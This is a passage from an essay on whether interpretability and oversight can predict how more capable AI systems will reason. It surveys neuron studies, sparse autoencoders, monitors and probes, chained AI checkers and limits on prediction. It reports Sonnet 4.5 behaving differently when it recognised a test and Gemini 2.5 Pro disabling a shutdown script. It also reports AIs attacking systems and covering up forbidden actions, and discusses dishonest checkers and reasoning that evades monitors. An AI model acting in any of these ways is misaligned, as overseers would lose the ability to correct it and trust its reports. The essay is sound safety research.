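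This kind of rereading can be too easy, because an ingenious person can find something that almost any set of objects has in common. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, all from Italy. Ball uses the example to illustrate Cammarata's method, but a sceptic could use it too. "Italian" would be a good explanation only if the neuron also responded to Italian things not on the original list. The V shape does fairly well by this standard, because it sorts pictures that contain neither cats nor cars.

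The 2020 paper also described a circuit (a group of connected neurons) in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and his co-author Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

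### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron extends what it already detects to related things during training, then extends those in turn. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

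Superposition implies that knowing one of a neuron's meanings reveals very little about the others, but if Cammarata is right that the meanings are related, a researcher who knows one can look for the rest nearby. He describes a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found more "pr" words.

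Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly legible. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to mix unrelated concepts, the small ones should have been hard to interpret. But a network that labels pictures is much simpler than one that can plan a cyberattack, so this result can't settle whether language models can be fully understood.

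Cammarata expects the work to get easier with progress, as a jigsaw or crossword does. Each neuron feeds others, so once researchers know what one does, they have fewer plausible explanations for its neighbours. He therefore suspects that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts that matter most for safety. He considers "deception" a useful starting label, but thinks the mechanisms behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that people will discover only by looking. On this point he is close to Soares, who also doubts that deception is a separate ingredient that a detector could pick out.

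Another advantage of studying neurons is that researchers know exactly how many a network has, so they could tell when they had explained them all, whereas nobody knows how many features a sparse autoencoder should find. Cammarata suggests that studying neurons and circuits directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels this suggestion highly speculative.

### How many neurons people can explain

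In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata started a project to explain neurons automatically, described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). It covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and succeeded with about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure. Cammarata now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the small sample isn't a serious problem.

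But the two figures measure different things. In 2023 the researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron, then used the explanation to simulate how strongly the neuron would respond to each piece of a text. The explanation's score was how well the simulated activations matched the real ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. The 70% is the share of neurons with one main meaning. A neuron could easily have one main meaning and fail the 2023 test, because a correct explanation can be too vague to predict how strongly the neuron will fire. GPT-4 also wrote some poor explanations, and OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the project that they were worse than those written by humans. So part of the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and part from an easier question, but the figures don't show how much comes from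 each.

The essay's headline figure comes from a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each direction separately as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, the headline figure, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles is more generous than counting neurons, because a neuron with one job in each direction counts as two successes.

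Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single concept. One of his examples is a neuron for feeling vindicated when something cheap outperforms a pricier rival, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is one concept. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures.

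Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such judgements. The researchers had AI agents describe the neurons of another Qwen model in plain English, and then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. A second AI that read a description could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test was lenient, because it is much easier to distinguish text about Colorado from random text than from text about Utah. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement would have repaired.

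They also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions thus gave correct predictions about inputs the researchers had invented, which is a small step towards predicting how a fledgling AI would reason as a superintelligence. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

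### What a neuron adds to the answer

Most descriptions of neurons cover what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, also examines what each neuron contributes to a model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel of John. The two topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

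Shone and Dunlap tested three old objections to studying neurons. The first is that a neuron mixes unrelated concepts, but they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that concepts change form from layer to layer, but when the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The third is that networks spread facts over many neurons, which turned out to be true, since the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. However, those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still read it.

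Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reached a compatible result before Cammarata's essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Roughly speaking, tracing how a model produces an answer takes no more of its own neurons than it would take features found by training a second network.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested practical uses for neurons. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through further training. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods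 they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who only questioned such a model might wrongly conclude that it had no dangerous knowledge.

### Legible parts and an illegible plan

Reactions to Cammarata's essay varied widely. Ball wrote that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the essay had real insights but didn't show that researchers would soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment.

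Nanda mainly worries that people could understand some of what each neuron does but miss what the neurons do together. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with a neuron for socks. The same problem appears in Soares's story of the delayed experiments, where every method the AI used was harmless on its own. Amodei raises a version of it when he asks what people would do if they had identified every concept and circuit in a model. He concedes that there is still a gap between having that list and making the model safer.

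*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Those 286,000 neurons form around 41 billion possible pairs for a single token, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons. Most pairs surely don't matter, and the weights show which neurons can influence which. But the growth makes it hard to believe that inspecting a complete list of neurons would be enough to reveal a plan.

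Cammarata wants to go beyond a list and study how neurons work together. He now thinks of a neuron less as a noun than as a gate that lets some information through and blocks the rest. Tigges and colleagues trace some circuits, but their main predictive tests concern one neuron at a time.

They also relied on averages, which could hide rare behaviour. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that the model's ordinary predictions depend mostly on the strong activations. But if a model schemed against its operators in one conversation in a million, removing the mechanism responsible would barely change the average. To judge whether the model is safe, people would need to know what the weak activations do in that one conversation.

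### From a legible model to its successor

To predict how a fledgling AI's successor would reason, people would have to identify the fledgling's parts and also combine what they know about them into an explanation of the whole model's behavior, including rare behavior. So far, the evidence that people can do this covers short computations, such as recalling a fact or finding the capital of Texas.

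The explanation would also have to hold on inputs unlike those researchers used to develop it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks Goodfire to try its methods on nonsense text, attempts to trick the model, and random puzzles whose rules the model has to learn on the spot. testingthewaters suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Writing text that activates a neuron falls well short of this standard, because it predicts that neuron's activation but not what the model will do.

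The successor would also have to keep the mechanisms that matter. Shone and Dunlap offer some evidence that it would if it were the same model with further training. They compared models before and after such training and found that the new behaviour reused functions that neurons already had. They used small experimental models with deliberately planted behaviours, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

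Other evidence comes from larger models trained from scratch. Cammarata found legible neurons in InceptionV1 at every size he tried, and he reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks bigger models are easier to read because their neurons are more specialised. Bills and colleagues had found in 2023 that their method worked worse on larger models, but this may have been a fault of their tools. If Cammarata is right, people would have a good chance of reading a much larger successor once it existed, but they still couldn't predict what they would find in it by reading the fledgling AI. A researcher who had studied only the smallest version of InceptionV1 might have guessed that its car neuron would split into several in a larger version, but not which kinds of car each would detect.

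The work also has to be finished in time. AI agents can now do much of the labour of describing neurons, so the number of neurons is less of an obstacle than it was when Amodei wrote. But 2027 is weeks away, and Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved its main effort from full understanding to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

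## The view that interpretability is a partial check on the next system

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal thoughts seemed much harder. By 2025 he had changed his mind. After interviewing him, Robert Wiblin reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". Nanda kept leading an interpretability team because he thinks an unreliable check can still be worth having.

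### What an unreliable detector adds

Nanda argued in 2025 that people who distrust tests of a model's behaviour often forget to ask whether interpretability has equally serious problems. Its tools miss features and misdescribe some of those they find. Researchers have no correct answers to check their findings against, so they struggle to tell how much they understand. A model also seems to contain a long tail of odd special-case rules and half-learned patterns alongside its cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the cleaner part, but he isn't sure.

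Nanda thinks proving a negative is especially difficult. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception have learned something important, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% of it before they could rule deception out. But he isn't very confident in his pessimism, mainly because he doesn't feel able to predict what huge numbers of AI researchers working on the problem might discover.

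He argues for using the tools anyway because several imperfect checks can catch more than a single check can. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning catches 80% of its harmful plans, and a probe on its activations catches half. If the two fail independently, 10% of the plans escape both, compared with 20% for the monitor alone. If the probe catches only plans that the monitor would have caught anyway, it adds nothing. A mediocre tool is therefore most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the other tools. Probes also need so little compute that developers can run them all the time and use them to decide when to run a slower check that needs more.

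Nanda doubts that any such combination would reliably contain a superintelligence, since people can't reason well about how something far cleverer would get around their plans. But less capable systems will come first, and they could already be very dangerous if unchecked and very useful if controlled. A tool that improves the odds with those systems is worth having even if it later fails. Improving those odds is a more modest goal than Amodei's, which is to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

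### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda's team has reorganised its work along these lines. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that they no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now look for problems that matter for the safety of future AI, find a version of each that they can measure on today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

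Their main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model worked, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

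The researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet. The difference between 0% and 8% matters a great deal to people deciding whether to release a model, even if nobody can explain the rest of the network. But 8% may not be the model's true rate. Nanda and colleagues point out that a core difficulty with this kind of experiment is checking that the model's behaviour changed because it stopped suspecting a test, not because of the intervention's side effects.

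In another case the team could work from the model's written reasoning and didn't need to look inside it. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like an AI resisting human control. After reading its reasoning, the team concluded that Gemini was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. They predicted that a clearer prompt would fix this. When they told Gemini that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

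### Why sparse autoencoders disappointed

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the networks that turn a model's activations into lists of possible concepts. In a standard version, the autoencoder takes the activations $h$ and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $f$ records how strongly each supposed concept is present, and $\hat{h}$ is the attempt to rebuild $h$ from $f$ alone. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make this quantity small:

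$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many concepts at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Raising $\lambda$ makes the descriptions shorter and easier to read, but they leave out more of what the model was computing.

Researchers can measure how much is missing by replacing $h$ with $\hat{h}$ and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that even with the best autoencoders of the time, this usually made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing the activations at several layers, as researchers would have to do to trace a computation, could make the predictions worse still. Nanda broadly agreed in a reply but cautioned that lost accuracy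 is hard to convert into computing power.

Bushnaq also explained why many people hadn't noticed the problem. Researchers usually reported the rise in the model's prediction error on a linear scale. But an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model needs far more training to make the same improvement when it is already good. An autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the error by only a small fraction of a unit.

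Nanda and colleagues now think they should have spent less time improving the trade-off between the accuracy and brevity of descriptions and more time checking whether the descriptions were useful. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable concepts would handle inputs unlike its training data better than an ordinary probe would, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at helping to remove knowledge from models, and with Sonnet 4.5 they failed to beat a direction derived from a single pair of prompts. Earlier in 2025, Kramár and the rest of the team had announced in a post on their negative results that they were giving autoencoders a lower priority.

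They hadn't decided that autoencoders were useless. The method has helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, or signs that a model was planning ahead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described autoencoders as a valuable tool. The negative results also concern only this method, so they don't count directly against the work on individual neurons that Cammarata and others published in 2026, although that work will have to pass the same kind of practical test.

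### What carries over to the next model

Nanda and colleagues accept that most findings about a model very different from future systems won't be directly useful. Studying such a model mainly teaches researchers which methods work. On this view, people would develop methods on a fledgling AI and use them to examine each new system when it arrived, rather than forecast a superintelligence's reasoning from the fledgling.

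This view assumes that the next system will be similar enough to today's for the methods to work. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, at least if they arrive soon. If they were wildly different, the team says, nearly all experimental safety research, including interpretability, would lose value.

Some critics think researchers who take the pragmatic approach give up too early. One commenter on the post objected to choosing research by its likely payoff within ten years, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Another replied that most of the world's progress comes from modest improvements, which could also substantially reduce the risks from AI. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, warns that when researchers have to compete with simpler methods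 on practical tasks, work that scores well survives whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

That would be a serious loss for anyone making long-range forecasts. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5 exposed its misbehaviour but didn't explain why the model was disposed to misbehave, and people would need that explanation to judge whether a successor would be too. Nanda and colleagues partly address this by allowing researchers to set themselves tests of understanding, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving. They also want some of the field to keep doing basic science.

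### Reasoning that models don't write down

The Gemini investigation worked because the model had written its reasoning down. In 2025 Nanda thought having another AI read a model's written reasoning was probably a better early investment than interpretability. He knew the text could misrepresent what the model was doing. But he expected a model working at the limit of its ability to need the text for its intermediate steps, much as people need paper for long division.

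Models now rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026, explaining his team's new priorities, that Anthropic had found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He added that OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found the same trend when it tested models before their release. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The earlier models in the test could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

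The institute had expected something like this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

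Once a model can do hard mathematics without writing out its reasoning, people can no longer assume that a complicated plan would have to appear in writing, though the model won't necessarily use this ability to hide anything. Unverbalised reasoning must still happen in the model's activations, so Lindsey regards the trend as a reason to improve the tools that read activations and to use them sooner.

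He gives other reasons for wanting results within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AIs have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they had been instructed not to take. To investigate such incidents, people often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic also wants to predict how its training will affect the alignment of future models, which is closer to the forecasting problem than catching misbehaviour as it happens.

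The trend increases the need for interpretability without making it more accurate. If a monitor of written reasoning goes from missing 20% of harmful plans to missing 40%, and a probe independently catches half of those, the share that gets past both rises from 10% to 20%. The probe would catch twice as many plans that the monitor missed, but the two checks together would be less reliable.

### Checking one generation at a time

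If people can check only the next system, they might still try to reach superintelligence in small steps. They would verify one generation, use it to help verify the next, and so on. No one would have to predict the reasoning of a system ten generations away. Nanda thinks using AIs weaker than superintelligence, either to do safety research or to oversee other AIs, may be the only way to get high reliability.

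Transluce, the lab behind the demonstration with 9.9 and 9.11, is working on one version of such a checker. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training an AI on many experiments on another model so that it can answer people's questions about that model, such as whether the model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, or in which situations it deliberately underperforms.

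Companies may hand some of the checking to AIs whether or not they adopt a careful plan. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, the UK AI Security Institute's leaders warned the prime minister in a letter published on 30 November 2026 that AIs may soon write more code and run more experiments than people can review. Companies would then have to rely on other AIs to review the work, and errors those AIs missed could affect later generations of AI systems.

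Small errors add up over a long chain. Suppose that whenever one generation is trustworthy, there is a 98% chance that the next will be too, and that the chances are independent. After ten handovers, the chance that every generation has been trustworthy is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

Over ten steps, a procedure that sounds quite safe at each one would fail almost one time in five. If each step were 90% reliable, all ten would succeed only 35% of the time. Nanda has tentatively suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and at that rate all ten steps would succeed about 99% of the time. Nobody has measured how reliable a handover is, so these figures only illustrate how demanding the strategy is.

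The assumption that handovers fail independently is questionable. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the checking method has a fundamental flaw that ruins every handover, and otherwise it works perfectly. Each handover is still 98% reliable, but the whole chain also succeeds 98% of the time, instead of the 82% calculated by assuming independence. Shared causes of failure can therefore make a long chain safer than that calculation implies. But when people run several checks at the same handover, shared causes make it less safe than assuming independence would imply, because adding checks doesn't help if they all have the same blind spot.

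The reliability might also fall as the systems become more capable. If the chance of failure were 1% at the first handover and rose by one percentage point each time, to 10% at the tenth, all ten handovers would succeed only 57% of the time. There is some reason to expect a decline, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence justifying confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. For example, a model may easily recognize a test environment as artificial even if its predecessor did not.

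On the other hand, people might be able to correct their mistakes. The simple calculation treats every failure as permanent, but a flawed system could reveal itself in ordinary use, and its developers could go back to an earlier version. Let $P_n$ be the chance that the system is trustworthy after $n$ handovers. If people have a 50% chance at each step of finding an existing flaw and repairing it, then

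$$P_{n+1} = 0.98\,P_n + 0.5\,(1 - P_n)$$

This settles at about 96%, however long the chain is. The result depends heavily on finding the flaw before the system does irreversible harm, and on the system being unable to prevent the repair. Both conditions are easier to meet in the early generations. If the flawed system also checks its successor, it could hide its flaw and pass it on, and the chance of repair might drop close to zero.

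### Whether the checker has to be trustworthy

Yudkowsky and Soares object that a capable enough AI monitor may itself be dangerous, and their objection applies to these checkers too. Working in small steps partly answers it, because the first checker can be weak enough for people to examine with the tools they have, and each later checker only has to understand a system slightly more capable than itself.

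People can also ask a checker for evidence. Steinhardt wants the oversight model to turn a question into a criterion that people can test, then produce data that meets it. If the checker reports that a model deliberately fails at certain tasks when it thinks it is being tested, the checker can supply examples, and people can run them to confirm the problem without having to trust the checker.

This works much less well when the checker reports that it found nothing. An honest checker that searched thoroughly and a dishonest one that ignored a flaw could give the same report, and neither report would include an example. Nanda suggests questioning many copies of a model without letting them coordinate, and looking for inconsistencies. But copies with the same aims might give the same false answer without coordinating.

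Developers could also plant flaws in a model and see whether the checker finds them, as Anthropic has done with human investigators. This would expose an incompetent checker. A dishonest one might report the planted flaws and leave out a real one, if it could tell them apart. OpenAI's experience with artificial test environments suggests that telling them apart gets easier with each generation. In the first few handovers, people could redo a good part of the checker's search. Later they would have to accept its report that a system was safe without being able to repeat the search.

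## Whether a stronger mind can be predicted at all

To forecast how a successor would reason, people would have to predict a mind stronger than their own. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge faced this problem when he tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that extrapolation fails whenever a writer imagines intelligences greater than our own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, quotes his account and develops the idea with an example from chess.

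### Predicting the win but not the moves

Anyone who could predict every move IBM's Deep Blue would make could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So people who play worse than Deep Blue, including the programmers who built it, can't predict all its moves. The programmers still knew that it would try to win, and as it improved they had reason to be more confident that it would win, even though its next move became harder to predict.

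Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He isn't good enough at chess to tell Garry Kasparov's play from that of an ordinary grandmaster, so he would guess the same next move for either. He can still test his belief that Kasparov is better, because it implies that Kasparov would win a game between them. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can predict that they will get there, even though he can't predict any of the turns. That prediction depends on the friend's aims and competence, as a client's trust in an accountant does.

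This kind of prediction draws on knowledge of the stronger player's aim, which a list of probabilities for its next move doesn't contain. Suppose a novice faces Deep Blue in a position with 20 legal moves and gives each a 5% chance. Arbital's entry compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an invented player that picks its moves at random using the novice's probabilities. The novice has the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. A move that looks terrible probably is terrible if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the novice has probably missed something and should expect to lose sooner.

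The argument doesn't rule out predicting some of a stronger player's moves. A novice can often see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. The argument fails in very simple games, such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and a superintelligence could do no better.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* has a further qualification about predictions made "without machine aid". A commenter there points out that a person with a pencil and an enormous amount of time could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations. That person would know every move and could play as well as Deep Blue, so the argument still holds, but the ability doesn't have to be in the predictor's head.

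This matters because interpretability tools are a form of machine aid. People can copy an existing system, run it and record what happens inside. But a tool that could predict every decision of a system that doesn't exist yet would need roughly the same abilities as that system, so building the tool would mean building much of what people had hoped to examine in advance.

Vinge's argument leaves more room for predicting outcomes and aims. People can sometimes recognise a design's immediate function without knowing its final purpose. If they found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

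People can also predict some things that an agent won't do. In the example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a chess program can surprise a novice anywhere on the board, but the novice knows it won't knock the board over, because the program has no arm. An AI that can write software, hire people and order laboratory supplies has far more options, and people may not be able to list them all. If they can't, they would have to predict what it won't do from what it wants rather than from what it is able to do.

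Deep Blue's programmers could justify their belief about its aim by explaining how it searched possible sequences of moves and chose among them. Nobody wrote a trained network's aims into it this way, so people would have to find them by studying what the network does or how it works.

### Whether people have to run the system to find out

Peter Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) argues that studying how a network works may not help much with prediction, even if researchers can read every number in it. Park borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from ecologists. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without working through every moment in between, but computationally irreducible systems allow no such shortcut. The only way to learn their future state is to let them go through all the steps.

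A system can be irreducible without being random. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and in some automata, changing one cell at the start produces a completely different pattern later. Park thinks ecosystems and brains are irreducible in their interactions with their surroundings, and that very capable AIs plausibly will be too. If so, the most efficient way to find out what an AI will do in a given environment is to run it in exactly that environment.

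That is a problem for anyone who wants to know about a superintelligence before building one. Park proposes running dangerous AIs in secure facilities, like those virologists use for dangerous viruses. But he accepts that people can't recreate every environment the AI might meet, such as a world in which a standard form of encryption no longer works. A commenter called Erik said that a deceptive AI might behave well until it had a real opportunity to do otherwise, which is the same problem as in Soares's example of the mock dictator.

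Park's main historical warning is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain that many neuroscientists boycotted as premature. Another commenter, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, thought ordinary mismanagement and hype could explain its failure. Beren also pointed out that artificial neural networks are much easier to study than brains, because researchers can change any part and repeat an experiment on identical copies, which neuroscientists don't have.

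Park accepts that some features of irreducible systems can be predicted. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas even though they can't follow every molecule. Biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females without tracing the genes involved. Park thinks predictions that leave out the details are rarely this precise, and expects most of them to be limited in scope.

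Park's critics mostly want coarse predictions. Erik noted that people can't predict AlphaZero's chess moves without running it, but can predict that it will win. He imagined researchers finding a computation that checks whether an AI is still in a test environment, changing the result, and seeing the AI start trying to scam people. Erik called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but Park's argument doesn't rule it out. A third commenter, Beth, objected that Park's argument would also imply that people can't predict one another, since they are complex too, yet we do so quite well from goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed, and said his point was that it is hard to identify people's intentions from their brains.

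Both sides expect exact prediction to fail and some coarse prediction to succeed, but they disagree about whether reading a network's details will help with the coarse kind. Park's analogy with ecosystems doesn't prove that networks behave like them. One commenter observed that chemists also use simplified models, and that their predictions often hold up in new conditions, while ecologists' often don't. This is a difference of degree, but calling a system "irreducible" treats it as a yes-or-no question.

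Park would rather rely on simple principles and observed behaviour. Biologists infer from people's use of contraception, which separates sex from reproduction, that evolution gave animals a drive for sex rather than a direct concern for the number of their descendants. They learned this from behaviour and still know little about which genes produce the drive. However, they learned it after contraception had arrived, whereas a forecaster has to work from behaviour observed before the environment changes.

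### Two AIs with the same record

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an observer can conclude from such a record. Their assumptions favour the observer. The AI acts as if it has a causal model of the world and always picks the decision with the highest expected score under that model. The observer knows how decisions are scored and can see what each one leads to in a familiar environment. The AI's beliefs about what each decision leads to there are correct, so Bellot and colleagues call it "grounded" in that environment.

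Then something changes. Observers can rule out a decision if the AI would not make it under any world model that fits the record. The AI is *weakly predictable* after the change if they can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. Blood pressure has two possible levels, also labelled 0 and 1. In the records, treatment 0 helps 40% of patients and treatment 1 helps 60%. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1.

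The AI might have either of two world models, A or B. Both exactly reproduce the results of each treatment in the records. The table shows those results, followed by what each model predicts for patients on the drug.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Records: treatment 0 helps | Records: treatment 1 helps | A, on the drug: 0 helps | A, on the drug: 1 helps | B, on the drug: 0 helps | B, on the drug: 1 helps |
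|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Share helped | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would recommend treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and an AI with model B would recommend treatment 0. The two AIs would have agreed about every earlier patient, and the doctors could not tell from the records which one they had.

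The models differ only over types 2, 3 and 5, because the records contain no patient of these types with blood pressure at level 1. This makes it possible to work out how much the records settle. Let $g$ be the advantage that the AI expects treatment 1 to have over treatment 0 for patients on the drug. Of all patients, 40% already had blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 helped all of them and treatment 0 helped half, which contributes 0.4 to one side and 0.2 to the other. About the remaining 60%, the AI could believe anything. So

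$$0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) \;\le\; g \;\le\; (0.4 + 0.6) - 0.2$$

which puts $g$ between −0.4 and 0.8. Since it could be positive or negative, observers can't rule out either treatment, and the AI isn't even weakly predictable.

They could do better if the records contained more patients like the new ones. Suppose a share $q$ had blood pressure at level 1 and the treatments worked equally well among them as before. Observers could then be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1 if

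$$q > \tfrac{q}{2} + (1 - q)$$

which holds when $q$ is more than two thirds. Bellot and colleagues' general condition works in the same way. The more often the new circumstances occurred in the old environment, the easier it is to predict what the AI will do in them. Observing the AI in several environments also helps.

Another of their theorems shows that if the AI learns that some part of the world now works differently, and nobody has specified how, observers can't rule out any decision, however long the record. This seems closer to the situation of people forecasting a superintelligence, who know that its circumstances will be new but can't say how.

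The observers in these examples know what the AI is trying to achieve. If it instead has a private goal, and they know nothing about how that goal relates to the score, they again can't rule anything out. But suppose they know that the medical AI has its own idea of health, and that it agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure counts a patient as healthy. Then $g$ could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82, a wider range than before but narrower than the full range from −1 to 1.

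All these results concern certainty. Bellot and colleagues ask which world models fit the record, but not how probable each one is. If training tends to produce simple models, observers might have good reason to expect a particular decision even when they can't prove the AI will make it. But they would be relying on a theory of what training produces, which the record alone wouldn't supply.

### Asking an agent to reveal what it knows

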